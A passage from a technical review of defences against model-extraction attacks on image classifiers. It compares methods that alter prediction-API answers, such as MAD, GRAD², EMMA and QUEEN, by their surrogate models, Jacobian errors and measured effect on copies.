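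Other defenses also outperform GRAD² in some other settings. When the owner accepts a loss of five points on CIFAR-10, the knowledge-limited attacker's error is 25.9% under MAD and 22.4% under GRAD². On CUB200, Adaptive Misinformation outperforms GRAD² against the distribution-aware attacker as well when the owner accepts a loss of two points or more.

The results change again when the limit is on the L1 distance. At an average distance of 0.1, GRAD² raised the copy's error by less than two percentage points on every task, so a defence that barely changes the probabilities gives almost no protection. At a distance of 0.5, the copy's error for the knowledge-limited attacker on CIFAR-100 was 61.2% under Adaptive Misinformation and 56.8% under GRAD². Mazeika and colleagues averaged these distances over the attacker's queries, which puts Adaptive Misinformation at a disadvantage because that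 defence changes the answers to ordinary queries less.

The results at 0.5 also help show whether gradients are useful at all, which MAD's results left in doubt. When the owner's model is nearly certain of a class, a defense has little freedom in how it alters the answer. MAD, GRAD² and the baseline with a random wrong class all move about ε/2 from the predicted class to some other class, and differ mainly in which one they choose. The exception is that GRAD² leaves the answer almost unchanged if the predicted class already has the highest value. Against the distribution-aware attacker on CIFAR-10, the copy's error was 9.3% with a random class, 9.5% with MAD's choice and 15.5% with GRAD²'s. So the choice of class can matter a great deal, but MAD's choice was hardly better than a random one here.

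GRAD² differs from MAD in its objective, its direction and its use of a trained surrogate, so these comparisons don't show which change gave it the advantage. The advantage was also less consistent when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024. Each method did better in nine of 18 cases. GRAD² did better in five of the six at a loss of one point, and MAD did better in five of the six at a loss of five points. For the distribution-aware attacker on CIFAR-10 at a one-point loss, Wu and colleagues found that GRAD² led MAD by 1.4 points, compared with the 3.8 points that Mazeika and colleagues had found. At a five-point loss, the copy's error was 21.6% under MAD and only 14.1% under GRAD².

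In EMMA, the defence that Wu and colleagues proposed, the owner uses a surrogate to learn a fixed K × K matrix before any queries arrive, then multiplies every posterior by it. Answering a query therefore requires no gradient computation, and probability always moves between the same pairs of classes in the same proportions. For the knowledge-limited attacker on CIFAR-10, at a one-point loss, EMMA raised the copy's error to 38.2%, compared with 22.6% under GRAD².

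The pattern of the matrix seems to matter more than the amount of probability it moves. In a separate test on the same task, the copy had an error of 67.6% with the learned matrix and 28.6% with a matrix that moved the same amount of probability but spread it evenly over the wrong classes. The learned matrix also lowered the owner's accuracy by about one point more. This supports the idea that consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones, whether or not the owner recalculates them for each query.

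But EMMA's lead can come with heavy distortion of the model's answers, which owner accuracy does not measure. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the learned matrix moved 77% of the probability away from the original class. For a confident prediction, this is an L1 distance of about 1.5. Mazeika and colleagues excluded results with a distance above 1 from their tables, because an owner can still rank the correct label first while destroying nearly all the other information in the answer.

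Researchers have since applied gradient redirection to graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of linked items such as citations or products. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve defences, including one of this type. They conclude that these models are easy to copy with a moderate number of queries, and that most of the defences do not change this. Five of the twelve only help an owner prove theft or tampering, so this conclusion is weaker evidence against the other seven than it seems.

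### Planting a watermark in the copy

Because z can be any direction, the owner could also use it to teach the copy something specific. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with a watermark, a secret image paired with a label that the copy would not normally give it. An owner who later suspects that a model is a copy could show it the image and check whether it gives that label an unusually high probability.

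To plant the pair (x_w, y_w), they set z to the update that the copy would make if it trained on that pair directly:

z = −∇H(y_w, p(x_w))

Here p(x_w) is the copy's posterior for the watermark image. A small training step of size η along Gᵀỹ changes the copy's loss on the watermark by about −η⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩. Maximising the inner product therefore selects the answer that most reduces this loss, even though the attacker asked about a different image.

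With gradient redirection, the owner never has to share the watermark image. This is an advantage over an earlier watermark for prediction APIs, in which the owner returns wrong answers to a small fraction of the attacker's queries and later tests the suspected copy on those queries. In that scheme, the attacker has all of the test images in their own training set.

The researchers ran the experiment with knowledge-limited attackers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They planted one watermark in each copy, using an image from the owner's test set, and repeated each experiment three times with different random pairs. After training, the copies gave the chosen label a much higher probability on the watermark image than on other test images.

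However, the owner in this experiment had full access to the copy and recalculated z after every training step. A real owner lacks that access, so they would have to estimate both z and G from a surrogate. The watermark direction depends on the copy's current parameters, whereas the all-ones direction needs no estimate because it is the same for every model throughout training. Elsewhere in the paper, Mazeika and colleagues write that strong surrogates make it possible to reprogram a copy without access to it, but the watermark experiment doesn't test this.

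## Choosing and training the surrogate

MAD and gradient redirection both depend on gradients that the owner computes on the surrogate, so the owner has to decide what data to train the surrogate on, if any, and when to stop. In the first tests of these choices, Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from an untrained network, but Mazeika and colleagues found that untrained networks make poor surrogates.

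### An untrained network

The easiest surrogate to make is a network whose random weights the owner draws once and never changes. It needs no training data and no knowledge of the attacker. Orekondy and colleagues compared it, inside MAD, with surrogates at about 25%, 50% and 75% test accuracy. They used the VGG16 architecture and defended classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The random surrogate gave the best defence. They conjecture that a surrogate with a high loss gives a better gradient signal.

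The update formula suggests why this might be true of MAD. The defence measures every angle from the clean gradient, Jᵀ(y − p). An untrained surrogate gives all classes roughly equal probability, so y − p is large and points clearly towards the owner's top class. As the surrogate learns to agree with the owner's model, y − p shrinks to a small residual whose direction is close to arbitrary. MAD ignores the length of the clean gradient, so it gives this residual the same weight as a large, meaningful difference.

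A well-trained surrogate can make the defence fail badly, as the earlier example shows. The owner's posterior is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, only the output biases are trainable, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose the surrogate outputs (0.72, 0.19, 0.09). The clean gradient on this surrogate is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), which lowers the probability of cat slightly. The corner with the largest angle to this gradient is cat, at 168°, so the owner returns (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). This is the right answer with more confidence, and it would do the attacker very little harm. If the surrogate had output (0.68, 0.21, 0.11) instead, the solver would have moved the posterior towards dog.

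A random surrogate turns a real copy's updates. When Orekondy and colleagues trained copies that the defence had no access to, the average angle at a budget of 1 was between 34° and 38° on all three tasks. With the copy's exact parameters, they measured 24.9° on CIFAR-10, but those copies trained on one query at a time, whereas the others trained for 50 epochs in batches of 64. Clean updates become small late in training, so the same alteration turns them further. The larger angles therefore don't mean that a random surrogate is better than the exact parameters.

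### A network trained on the attacker's queries

Mazeika and colleagues note that the query set is the only concrete information the owner has about the attacker. So in their method, the owner runs the attack on the deployed model by labeling the queries with its true answers, training a surrogate on the resulting pairs, and stopping the training early.

To measure whether an answer designed on the surrogate also works on the real copy, they define a quantity called Transfer Performance:

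(1/|Q|) Σₓ [cos(Gᵀỹ, z) − cos(Gᵀy, z)]

The sum runs over the |Q| inputs x in the query set Q. The altered answer ỹ is computed using the surrogate, but G is the Jacobian of the real copy, which the researchers can compute because they run both the attack and the defence. The direction z is the all-ones vector. Each term is the cosine between the poisoned gradient and z, minus the cosine between the true answer's gradient and z. A positive average means that the alterations push the copy towards z, and zero or less means that transfer has failed. The measure does not show whether this push harms the copy, so the researchers also recorded the copies' final error.

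They trained surrogates for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on either the query set or the owner's training data, and stopped them after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs of a 50-epoch schedule. A surrogate stopped at 0 epochs is a random network. They then trained three copies for 50 epochs and computed Transfer Performance after each epoch.

Random surrogates transferred very poorly. Surrogates trained on the query set transferred better than those trained on the owner's data, and better transfer came with higher error in the finished copy. Surrogates with little training transferred best to copies in their first epochs, while those with more training transferred best to copies in later epochs. Stopping the surrogate's training at 10 epochs gave the strongest defence in most cases, and stopping at 20, 30 or 40 gave similar results to each other. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that transfer early in the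 copy's training matters more than transfer later on.

The learning rate may be part of the reason. The copies in these experiments are trained with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate starts high and falls towards zero. The learning rates of the first 25 epochs add up to about 82% of the total, so a gradient of the same size moves the parameters much further in the first half of training than in the second. A different stopping point might work better against an attacker who uses a different schedule.

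Mazeika and colleagues suggest that MAD's opposite result may be due to the surrogates' training data. They say that Orekondy and colleagues trained their surrogates on the owner's training data, which left them too unlike the copy to be useful. This is plausible, but Mazeika and colleagues tested surrogates only in GRAD², which uses a surrogate differently from MAD. GRAD² fixes z in advance, so only the surrogate's J affects its answers, and a well-trained surrogate can supply a better J without the problem of the vanishing clean gradient. MAD needs both J and p, so training may improve one and worsen the other. Testing MAD with a surrogate trained on the query set would help to separate the two explanations.

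GRAD²'s results also rest on the favourable assumption that all of the attacker's queries arrive in one batch before the attacker starts training. The owner can then train the surrogate on the complete query set before altering any answers. A real prediction API has to answer the first query before the second one arrives, so the owner would have to keep training the surrogate as queries come in, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. The owner would also need to know which queries belong to the attacker, although the same paper assumes that the owner may not know an attack is under way.

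### Estimating only the copy's outputs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, use the surrogate to estimate p and do without J altogether. Their aim is to reverse the clean gradient exactly:

Jᵀ(ỹ − p) = −Jᵀ(y − p)

Whatever J is, this holds if

ỹ = 2p − y

The altered answer is the true answer reflected through the copy's output, which reverses the gradient. For example, if the owner's posterior is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the copy outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the owner returns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). This changes the gradient in the copy's three logits from (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) to (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1).

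The formula often gives negative numbers, which can't be probabilities. For a copy at an earlier stage, with output (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), it gives (−0.3, 0.6, 0.7). The owner then returns the valid posterior with the highest cosine similarity to this vector, which amounts to setting the negative entries to zero and rescaling the rest. The result here is (0, 0.46, 0.54), and the poisoned gradient is still about 174° from the clean one.

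To estimate p, the owner divides their training data into separate subsets and trains one small network, called a shadow model, on each. For CIFAR-10, each subset has 500 images per class and training lasts five epochs. For each query, the owner picks some of the shadow models at random, averages their posteriors, and uses the average in place of p in the formula. The random choice makes the answers harder to predict.

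QUEEN uses a trigger instead of a fixed perturbation budget, so that ordinary customers mostly get true answers. The owner maps the deployed model's internal features to a plane and draws a disc around the centre of each class. The disc's radius is the average distance of the class's training images from the centre. Each new query that lands in the disc covers a small patch of it. Once the patches cover more than a set share of the disc (0.2 in the main experiments), the owner starts reversing gradients for that class. The paper gives conflicting rules for which queries trigger the reversal. Its list of cases requires a query to overlap with an earlier patch, but its description of the procedure requires that the query not overlap with one. Queries outside the disc get a milder alteration that keeps their label.

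The table shows the accuracy of copies that Chen and colleagues made with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries. The last column is the best result from seven attacks, including some that first try to reconstruct the true answers.

| Owner's task | Owner's accuracy, before and after | No defence | QUEEN, full answers | QUEEN, labels only | QUEEN, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% → 90.0% | 87.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
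| CIFAR-100 | 76.1% → 74.2% | 66.7% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 58.4% |
| CUB200 | 82.4% → 80.7% | 80.8% | 0.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| Caltech256 | 86.8% → 83.2% | 83.6% | 0.39% | 69.4% | 72.4% |

Every figure in the column for full answers is exactly the accuracy of guessing, so I would not read the column as a complete victory.

A copy scores 10% when it predicts the same class for every image or when its training has broken down. Training on the labels in the same answers produced a copy that scored 81.2% on CIFAR-10, so a copy that had fitted the answers should have scored far above 10%. An attacker would notice such a failure at once and train on the labels instead.

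QUEEN achieves little against an attacker who uses only labels. Copies trained on the undefended models' labels reached 83.8%, 54.5%, 73.1% and 73.0% accuracy on the four tasks, and the defence lowered these figures by 1.0 to 3.6 points. It also lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 1.7 to 3.7 points.

The reversal also applies only while the copy's output matches the estimate. The attacker trains on each stored answer many times, and with more training the copy moves towards the altered answer. What it finally learns depends on whether that answer still has the right label. The formula changes the top-1 label when the shadow models' lead for the owner's top class over some other class is less than half the owner's lead. In the first example above, the owner's model puts cat ahead of dog by 0.5, but the estimate puts it ahead by only 0.2, so the altered answer ranks dog first.

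Averaging several shadow models seems to add very little. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against two attacks that reconstruct the true answers, and the copy's accuracy never varied by more than 2.4 points. Leaving out J saves time. QUEEN, which omits it, took 4.3 seconds for a thousand CIFAR-10 queries, while MAD took 30.8 seconds.

### Retraining the copy inside the defence

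The surrogates described so far are fully trained on true answers or true labels before the owner alters any answers. The attacker's copy trains on altered answers, so it gradually diverges from the surrogate. Several defences deal with this by simulating the copy's training while the owner designs the alterations.

Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021), in *BODAME*, give the clearest statement of the problem. The owner has a true model f but deploys an altered model g with parameters θ. The attacker trains a copy h with parameters w on the answers of g. With ℓ as the loss between two outputs, the owner solves

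max over θ of E_owner[ ℓ(f(x), h(x; w\*)) ]

where w\* = argmin over w of E_attacker[ ℓ(g(x; θ), h(x; w)) ]

subject to E_owner[ ℓ(f(x), g(x; θ)) ] ≤ ε

E_owner and E_attacker are averages over the owner's and the attacker's inputs. The first line makes the finished copy as wrong as possible on the owner's task. The second describes the attacker's training, and the third keeps the deployed model close to the true one. (Here ε limits an average loss, not the L1 distance for each answer. Mori and colleagues use the word "surrogate" for g, the model that customers query, and not for the simulated copy.)

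The difficulty is that w\* depends on θ through an entire training run. Mori and colleagues handle this by differentiating through each training step of the simulated copy, which shows how a change in θ would alter the final copy. This requires the owner to know the attacker's queries, architecture, loss, learning rates, order of training and starting weights. They admit that these assumptions are stronger than those of earlier work and present the method partly as a way to explore the limits of defence.

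One of their theorems describes such a limit. Suppose that the attacker's inputs cover the same region as the owner's, that the copy can represent any model the owner might deploy, and that the same loss measures both the damage and the distortion. Then no choice of θ can push the copy's loss above ε, because the attacker can reproduce g exactly and g is within ε of f. Similar reasoning applies to defences that alter answers one at a time. With thorough training and enough queries like the owner's data, a copy should become about as good as the defended model. Any further damage must come from a shortage of queries, imperfect training or a difference between the attacker's inputs and the owner's.

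Their experiments fit this. In one, the owner's task covered the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. When the attacker sent images of 7, 8 and 9, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 20 points, while the deployed model was 98.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the true model. The defence worked less well when the attacker's digits overlapped with the owner's. The test was small, with 15 simulated training steps and only the final layers trainable. The copy had also been trained beforehand on labelled examples of all ten digits, so the defence's answers damaged a model that already worked.

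EMMA, the defence of Wu and colleagues, makes the problem much smaller. The owner no longer looks for a whole deployed model, only for the K × K matrix that multiplies every posterior. The surrogate starts out as in GRAD², with a short period of training on the query set. The owner then repeats these steps on batches of queries:

1. Take a trial training step with the surrogate on answers altered by the current matrix.
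2. Adjust the matrix to lower a defence loss, differentiating through the trial step.
3. Set any negative entries of the matrix to zero and rescale each row to sum to one.
4. Discard the trial step and train the surrogate for one real step on answers altered by the new matrix.

If k is the owner's top-1 label for a query, the defence loss is

−λ log ỹₖ − (1 − λ) log(1 − pₖ)

where p is the surrogate's output after the trial step. The first term keeps probability on the right label in the altered answer, and the second penalises the surrogate for predicting that label. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The owner looks only one step ahead, which is far cheaper than following a full training run, but the surrogate does learn from altered answers as a real copy would.

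When the owner lost one point of accuracy, EMMA's lead over GRAD² was smaller against distribution-aware attackers than against knowledge-limited ones, by more than 11 points on both CIFAR tasks but less than 3 on CUB200. The distribution-aware attacker's copies reached 84.1% accuracy against EMMA and 87.3% against GRAD² on CIFAR-10, 56.7% and 58.4% on CIFAR-100, and 36.4% and 50.3% on CUB200.

*MISLEADER* replaces the query set with simulated queries, which the owner makes by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring their own training images. The owner then trains a new model to deploy, alternating between two steps. In one, they train a simulated copy to match the new model on the altered images. In the other, they train the new model to differ from the copy on those images while staying close to the original model on clean ones. The owner trains three such models with different architectures,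 each against a simulated copy of the same architecture, and returns the average of the three models' posteriors.

This treats the two-level problem more loosely than BODAME or EMMA does. The owner holds the simulated copy fixed while changing the deployed model, so the calculation neither predicts how the copy will respond to the changes nor prevents it from following them.

The measured effects are nevertheless large. The attackers in the table generate their own queries. They use 20 million for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100 when they receive probabilities, and 8 million and 10 million respectively when they receive labels. The copies are ResNet-18 networks, and MAD and GRAD² each have a budget of 1.

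| Owner's task | Answers used | No defence | MAD | GRAD² | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 87.4% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 58.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 84.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels | 72.6% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 55.8% |

Against Knockoff Nets, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100. The owner's accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, because averaging three networks is usually more accurate than using one. The ensemble may also account for part of the protection, since the copy is a single network that has to imitate the combined behaviour of three. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the defence works as a whole than that the simulated copy contributes to it.

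### How much the owner must know in advance

The methods differ most in what they require the owner to know about the attack:

| Defence | Stand-in for the copy | Training data for the stand-in | What the owner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | One random network | None | Nothing about the attacker |
| GRAD² | One network, stopped early | The attacker's queries with true answers | The query set |
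| QUEEN | Several shadow models | Separate parts of the owner's data | Which queries belong together |
| BODAME | A simulated copy | The attacker's queries with altered answers | The query set and every detail of training |
| EMMA | A simulated copy | The attacker's queries with altered answers | A query set |
| MISLEADER | One simulated copy per deployed network | Distorted versions of the owner's data | Nothing about the attacker |

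Some evidence suggests that the owner does not need the exact queries. After solving their problem once, Mori and colleagues trained new copies on 768 fresh queries from the same distribution, and these did about as badly as the original copy. Wu and colleagues changed the distribution. On both CIFAR tasks, they learned a matrix on the distribution-aware query set and used it against the knowledge-limited attacker. It still gave considerable protection compared with a matrix learned on that attacker's queries. An owner could therefore prepare a matrix from public images before any attack begins, without assuming that all queries arrive at once.

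It is less clear that the same would work for GRAD². Its surrogates did worse when trained on the owner's data, so the choice of images matters, but Mazeika and colleagues compared only the attacker's exact queries with the owner's data. Public images that resemble the attacker's queries would fall somewhere between the two. Live traffic would be another mixture, with the attacker's queries scattered among those of ordinary customers.

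### When the copy has a different architecture

The owner usually doesn't know the copy's architecture either, but this seems to matter less than the training data. Orekondy and colleagues kept the same VGG16 surrogate for MAD on CIFAR-10 while training VGG16, ResNet34 and DenseNet copies, and the defence worked about equally well against all three. Mazeika and colleagues trained VGG16 copies on answers designed with a Wide ResNet surrogate (WRN-40-2), and GRAD² lost almost none of its effect.

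Gradients from one network can be useful against another with a different number of parameters because neither defence needs the individual entries of G to match. The angles in MAD depend only on the inner products between the rows of G, which form a K × K table for a network of any size. GRAD² needs only the ranking of the K class values. Its all-ones direction exists in every architecture and stays the same if a layer's hidden units are reordered, whereas most other directions would lose their meaning in a network that arranged its units differently.

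Both tests used convolutional image classifiers, so the results give little guidance about a copy with a very different design, such as a vision transformer.

*MISLEADER* reports a stronger effect of architecture, but it concerns the deployed model. When the owner deployed only one of the three networks, copies with the same architecture were the most accurate, and copies with a different one were much less accurate. The simulated copy also shared the deployed network's architecture, so the defence was weakest when the simulation best matched the real copy. A network can probably reproduce a similar network's outputs more easily, and in this experiment that advantage outweighed any benefit to the owner from a more faithful simulation.

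## What errors in the estimated Jacobian and outputs do to the defence

A surrogate never matches the attacker's copy exactly, so the owner's estimates of the Jacobian and outputs are both somewhat wrong. The two errors harm the defence in different ways, and the update formula separates their effects.

### Separating the two errors

An altered answer ỹ adds the shift s = Jᵀ(ỹ − y) to the clean update u = Jᵀ(y − p). Only u contains the copy's output p, so an error in the estimate of p changes the calculated angle between u and the poisoned update u + s, but not the calculated shift.

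This also holds for other losses. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) considered a copy trained to output n numbers by minimising the mean squared error. Its update is −(2/n)Jᵀ(F(x) − y), where F(x) is the copy's output and J its Jacobian. They point out that the owner has to approximate both J and F(x) with a surrogate. However, subtracting the clean update from the poisoned one removes F(x), just as it removes p above.

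Even with a perfect surrogate, a shift s that is shorter than the clean update u can't turn the update by more than arcsin(‖s‖/‖u‖), which is less than 90°. Turning it by more than 90° requires a shift longer than the update. A small budget rarely allows a shift that long early in training, when the copy is still far from the true answer. This is a deduction from the formula, as are the calculations in the next two subsections.

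In practice the owner can't correct the error in the estimated Jacobian J without affecting the error in the estimated outputs p, or vice versa. J and p both come from the surrogate's weights, so another epoch of training changes both.

### When the estimated output is wrong

In the earlier three-class example, only the output biases are trainable, so J is the identity matrix. The owner's posterior is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox. The owner assumed an untrained copy, returned (0.506, 0.144, 0.350), and expected an angle of 43.5°.

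Suppose the real copy is nearly trained and outputs (0.68, 0.21, 0.11). The clean update is then (0.02, −0.01, −0.01), the poisoned update is (−0.174, −0.066, 0.240), and the angle between them is about 135°. The surrogate's Jacobian was exactly right, so the whole discrepancy comes from p.

The shift is the same for both copies, with a length of about 0.32. The untrained copy's clean update has a length of 0.45, so the shift can change its direction but not reverse it. The nearly trained copy's clean update has a length of only 0.024. The shift is 13 times as long, so it almost entirely determines the direction of the poisoned update. The same altered answer therefore changes the update's direction much more late in training than early on.

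A large angle doesn't necessarily mean the copy learns a wrong label. If the nearly trained copy keeps training on this answer, its output moves towards (0.506, 0.144, 0.350), where cat is still the most probable class.

A copy would also need other training data, such as accurate answers to similar pictures, to reach (0.68, 0.21, 0.11). If it starts with equal probabilities and takes small steps on the altered answer alone, the angle rises from 43.5° to about 107° as the copy approaches that answer and the poisoned update becomes tiny. The average angle over a whole training run can therefore be large partly because it includes many late steps that hardly move the copy.

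How much an output error matters depends on the defence. GRAD² with the all-ones direction chooses the same answer whatever p is, so the error changes only the effect of that answer. MAD uses p to choose the answer. QUEEN, which returns 2p − y to reverse the update, is the most exposed. If the owner uses an estimate p̂ in place of p, the poisoned update becomes

−Jᵀ(y − p) + 2Jᵀ(p̂ − p)

so the error enters at double strength. With an estimate of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the owner returns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). For a copy that actually outputs (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the poisoned update is (0.1, 0, −0.1), only 23° from the clean one. The owner intended a complete reversal, but the copy still moves largely in the right direction.

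### When the estimated Jacobian is wrong

Gradient redirection uses the Jacobian only to rank the classes by their values Gz, so an error that scales or shifts all the values together doesn't affect the result. Small, uneven errors are also harmless unless they change which class gains probability or which classes lose it.

In the earlier redirection example, the posterior was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the budget was 0.4 and the estimated values were (−1, 0.5, 2). The owner moved 0.2 from the first class to the third and expected the objective to rise by 0.6. If the copy's true values are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.9), the same move is still the best one available, though it gains only 0.26. But if the true values are (1, 0.5, −0.5), the ranking is reversed. The move then changes the objective by

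−0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.3

and pushes the copy away from the chosen direction. With the correct ranking, the owner would have returned (0.8, 0.2, 0) and gained 0.2.

One bound covers both cases. Suppose each estimated value is within δ of the true one after adding the same constant to all of them, chosen for the best fit. The alteration changes the probabilities by at most ε in total, so the real gain is at least the planned gain minus δε. In the reversed case, δ is 2.25 and the bound is 0.6 − 2.25 × 0.4 = −0.3, which equals the real gain.

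Deriving δ from an error in the Jacobian is much harder. The error in one class value is the inner product of z with the error in one row of G. For the all-ones direction, it can be as large as √D times the length of the row error, and √D is about 4,900 for a network with 24 million parameters. Most errors would largely cancel in the sum, so this worst case is a poor guide to the error of a real surrogate. If the surrogate and the copy have different architectures, their Jacobians have different numbers of columns, so only the K class values can be compared.

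There seems to be no published bound on how much protection a given Jacobian error costs. Mazeika and colleagues measured transfer only by experiment.

The closest theory concerns knowledge of the attacker more broadly. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) rates a defence by how many queries an attacker needs to copy the original to within a given error. It compares the cost of those queries with the cost of collecting enough ordinary data to reach the same error, and compares defences only at equal loss to honest customers. It analyses owners who know the attacker's learning algorithm separately from those who don't, and concludes that effective alterations need a structure specific to the attack. This supports using a surrogate in general, but the measure doesn't include the Jacobian, so an owner can't use it to determine how accurate the surrogate has to be.

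### Measured angles with known and unseen copies

Orekondy and colleagues measured the angles that MAD produced, both when the defence had the copy's exact parameters and when it used a surrogate. These are the averages:

| Budget ε | Known copy, CIFAR-10 | Unseen copy, MNIST | Unseen copy, FashionMNIST | Unseen copy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.3° | 0.4° | 0.3° |
| 0.1 | 4.4° | 2.9° | 3.6° | 3.5° |
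| 0.5 | 15.9° | 17.1° | 17.5° | 18.8° |
| 1 | 24.9° | 37.8° | 34.5° | 37.0° |
| 2 | 114.7° | 76.5° | 81.0° | 91.3° |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. The text gives the CIFAR-10 angle as 114.7° when the defence had access to the copy and 76.5° when it did not. But the panels of the plot appear in the order MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 76.5° in the first and 91.3° in the third. The text probably gives the MNIST value by mistake. If so, losing access reduced the CIFAR-10 angle by about 23°, not 38°.

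Even this difference isn't due to surrogate error alone, because the known copy trained on one query at a time, while the unseen copies trained in batches over many epochs at ten times the learning rate. The defence against the known copy also recalculated the altered answer at every training step, which no prediction API could do.

At budgets of 0.5 and 1, the unseen CIFAR-10 copy had the larger angles. MAD's solver is a heuristic and might fall a few degrees short by chance, but the unseen copies' extra late steps more likely explain a gap of 12°.

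The jump between ε = 1 and ε = 2 occurs because MAD mixes the true answer with a corner of the simplex. When the prediction is confident and the corner represents a wrong class, the distance between them is close to 2. A budget of 1 therefore gives an equal mixture, which preserves half of the clean update. A budget of 2 always reaches the corner, so the owner returns a bare label, usually a wrong one, and none of the clean update remains. The largest angles in the table thus come from giving the attacker wrong labels with full certainty.

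### Why a random surrogate still protects

Although random surrogates transfer very poorly, GRAD² still raised the copy's error in the tests where it used one.

Part of the explanation is that the transfer measure records only movement towards the all-ones direction. If a poor surrogate effectively picks classes at random, the pushes towards and away from that direction cancel on average, and the score is close to zero. But each altered answer still shifts the copy by Jᵀ(ỹ − y), and a shift in some other direction can also do harm.

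The last layer also needs very little estimating. In an ordinary classifier, each logit has its own weights in the last layer, and all logits are computed from the same features h from the layer below. The last-layer gradients of two different logits are therefore perpendicular and equally long, whether or not the network is trained. In the owner's angle calculations, this layer contributes an identity matrix multiplied by ‖h‖² + 1. A random surrogate gets this pattern right, apart from the scale, but it can get the contribution of the earlier layers wrong.

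For the last layer, almost any wrong class works about as well as another. Suppose there are ten classes, the owner's model is certain of the answer, and the copy gives every class a probability of 0.1. Moving half of the owner's probability to any wrong class then turns the last-layer update by the same angle, about 48°. The average of 37° on unseen CIFAR-10 copies is therefore not evidence that the surrogate helped to pick a good wrong class. The earlier layers do seem to help, since MAD did better on MNIST than the version with the identity matrix.

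A wrong label also harms the copy regardless of which Jacobian the owner used to choose it. If the altered answer for an image of a cat ranks fox above cat, and the copy learns to reproduce that answer, the copy will classify the image as a fox.

### Why the all-ones direction might carry over between architectures

The all-ones direction exists in every network, but that doesn't explain why it should rank the classes in the same order in two different ones. A network with one hidden layer shows what the ranking depends on. Let each hidden unit add up its weighted inputs and a bias, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every parameter rises by a small amount η, the output of each active unit rises by ηs, where s is one plus the sum of the inputs. Logit k then rises by η times

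s Σᵢ wₖᵢ + Σᵢ hᵢ + 1

where both sums run over the active units, hᵢ is the output of unit i and wₖᵢ is its weight for class k. The last two terms are the same for every class. When s is positive, the class with the highest value is therefore the one with the largest sum of weights from the active units.

In two networks with random weights, these sums are unrelated, which is consistent with the poor transfer of random surrogates. Training makes the sums depend on the data. A step on an answer y changes the weights of class k in proportion to (yₖ − pₖ)h. Because h is never negative, the sum rises for classes with a higher probability in the answer than in the network's output, and falls for the others. Two networks trained on the same answers should therefore develop similar rankings, even with different numbers of hidden units.

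This could also explain why surrogates trained on the attacker's queries transferred better than those trained on the owner's data. The CIFAR training sets contain the same number of images of each class, whereas a classifier's outputs on an attacker's images usually favour some classes. But this is a conjecture based on a very small network. In deeper networks, the features change during training, and many image classifiers rescale their features between layers, so the relation may be much weaker.

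There is little direct evidence. Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² on a VGG-16 copy, but they measured the copy's error rather than how far it moved along the all-ones direction. Corrupted answers could damage both architectures without moving them in the same direction.

### Deflected gradients or corrupted answers

The poisoned update Jᵀ(ỹ − p) is zero when the copy's output p equals the altered answer ỹ, whatever J is. A copy that fits the altered answers perfectly therefore has the same outputs on the query set regardless of the path it took. Gradient deflection can matter only if the copy stops training before it fits the answers, or if different paths lead to copies that agree on the queries but differ on the test images.

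Tang and colleagues build their analysis on this end point by treating any attack as equivalent to one in which the attacker first converts the altered answers into some final answers and then fits those exactly. They prove that if the copy has the owner's architecture and the loss is sufficiently smooth, the squared distance between the two models' parameters is at least (2/M) times the extra loss in the final answers, where M measures how sharply the loss can curve.

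One of their own defences, ModelGuard-W, follows from this view and uses neither a surrogate nor gradients. It assumes the attacker trains on the answers as received. The owner picks the valid answer ŷ that minimises Σₖ ŷₖ log yₖ, within the L1 budget and with the top-1 label unchanged. This moves probability towards the classes that are least likely under the owner's model, much as MAD does when the identity matrix replaces the Jacobian.

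Corrupted answers can in principle make the copy's error arbitrarily large without any deflection. Mori and colleagues prove this for models that predict one number from one input, when the attacker's inputs lie in a different interval from the owner's. The owner adds a constant C to every answer in the attacker's interval and leaves the other answers alone, so honest customers notice nothing. If neither the original nor the copy can change by more than L per unit of input, then at a distance r from the attacker's interval the copy is too high by at least C − 2Lr. With L = 1, r = 2 and C = 10, the error is at least 6. (The printed proof swaps the two intervals, but the argument works either way.) A classifier's owner can't make C arbitrarily large, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The owner would also need the attacker's queries to differ recognisably from those of honest customers.

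The experiments of Mazeika and colleagues give some idea of the proportions. Their random-class baseline uses no gradients, so its effect shows what corruption without any targeting can do. The table gives the increase in the copy's error, in percentage points, when each defence changes the answers by an average L1 distance of 0.5:

| Owner's task | Attacker | Random class | MAD | GRAD² | Random class as a share of GRAD² |
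|---|---|---|---|---|---|
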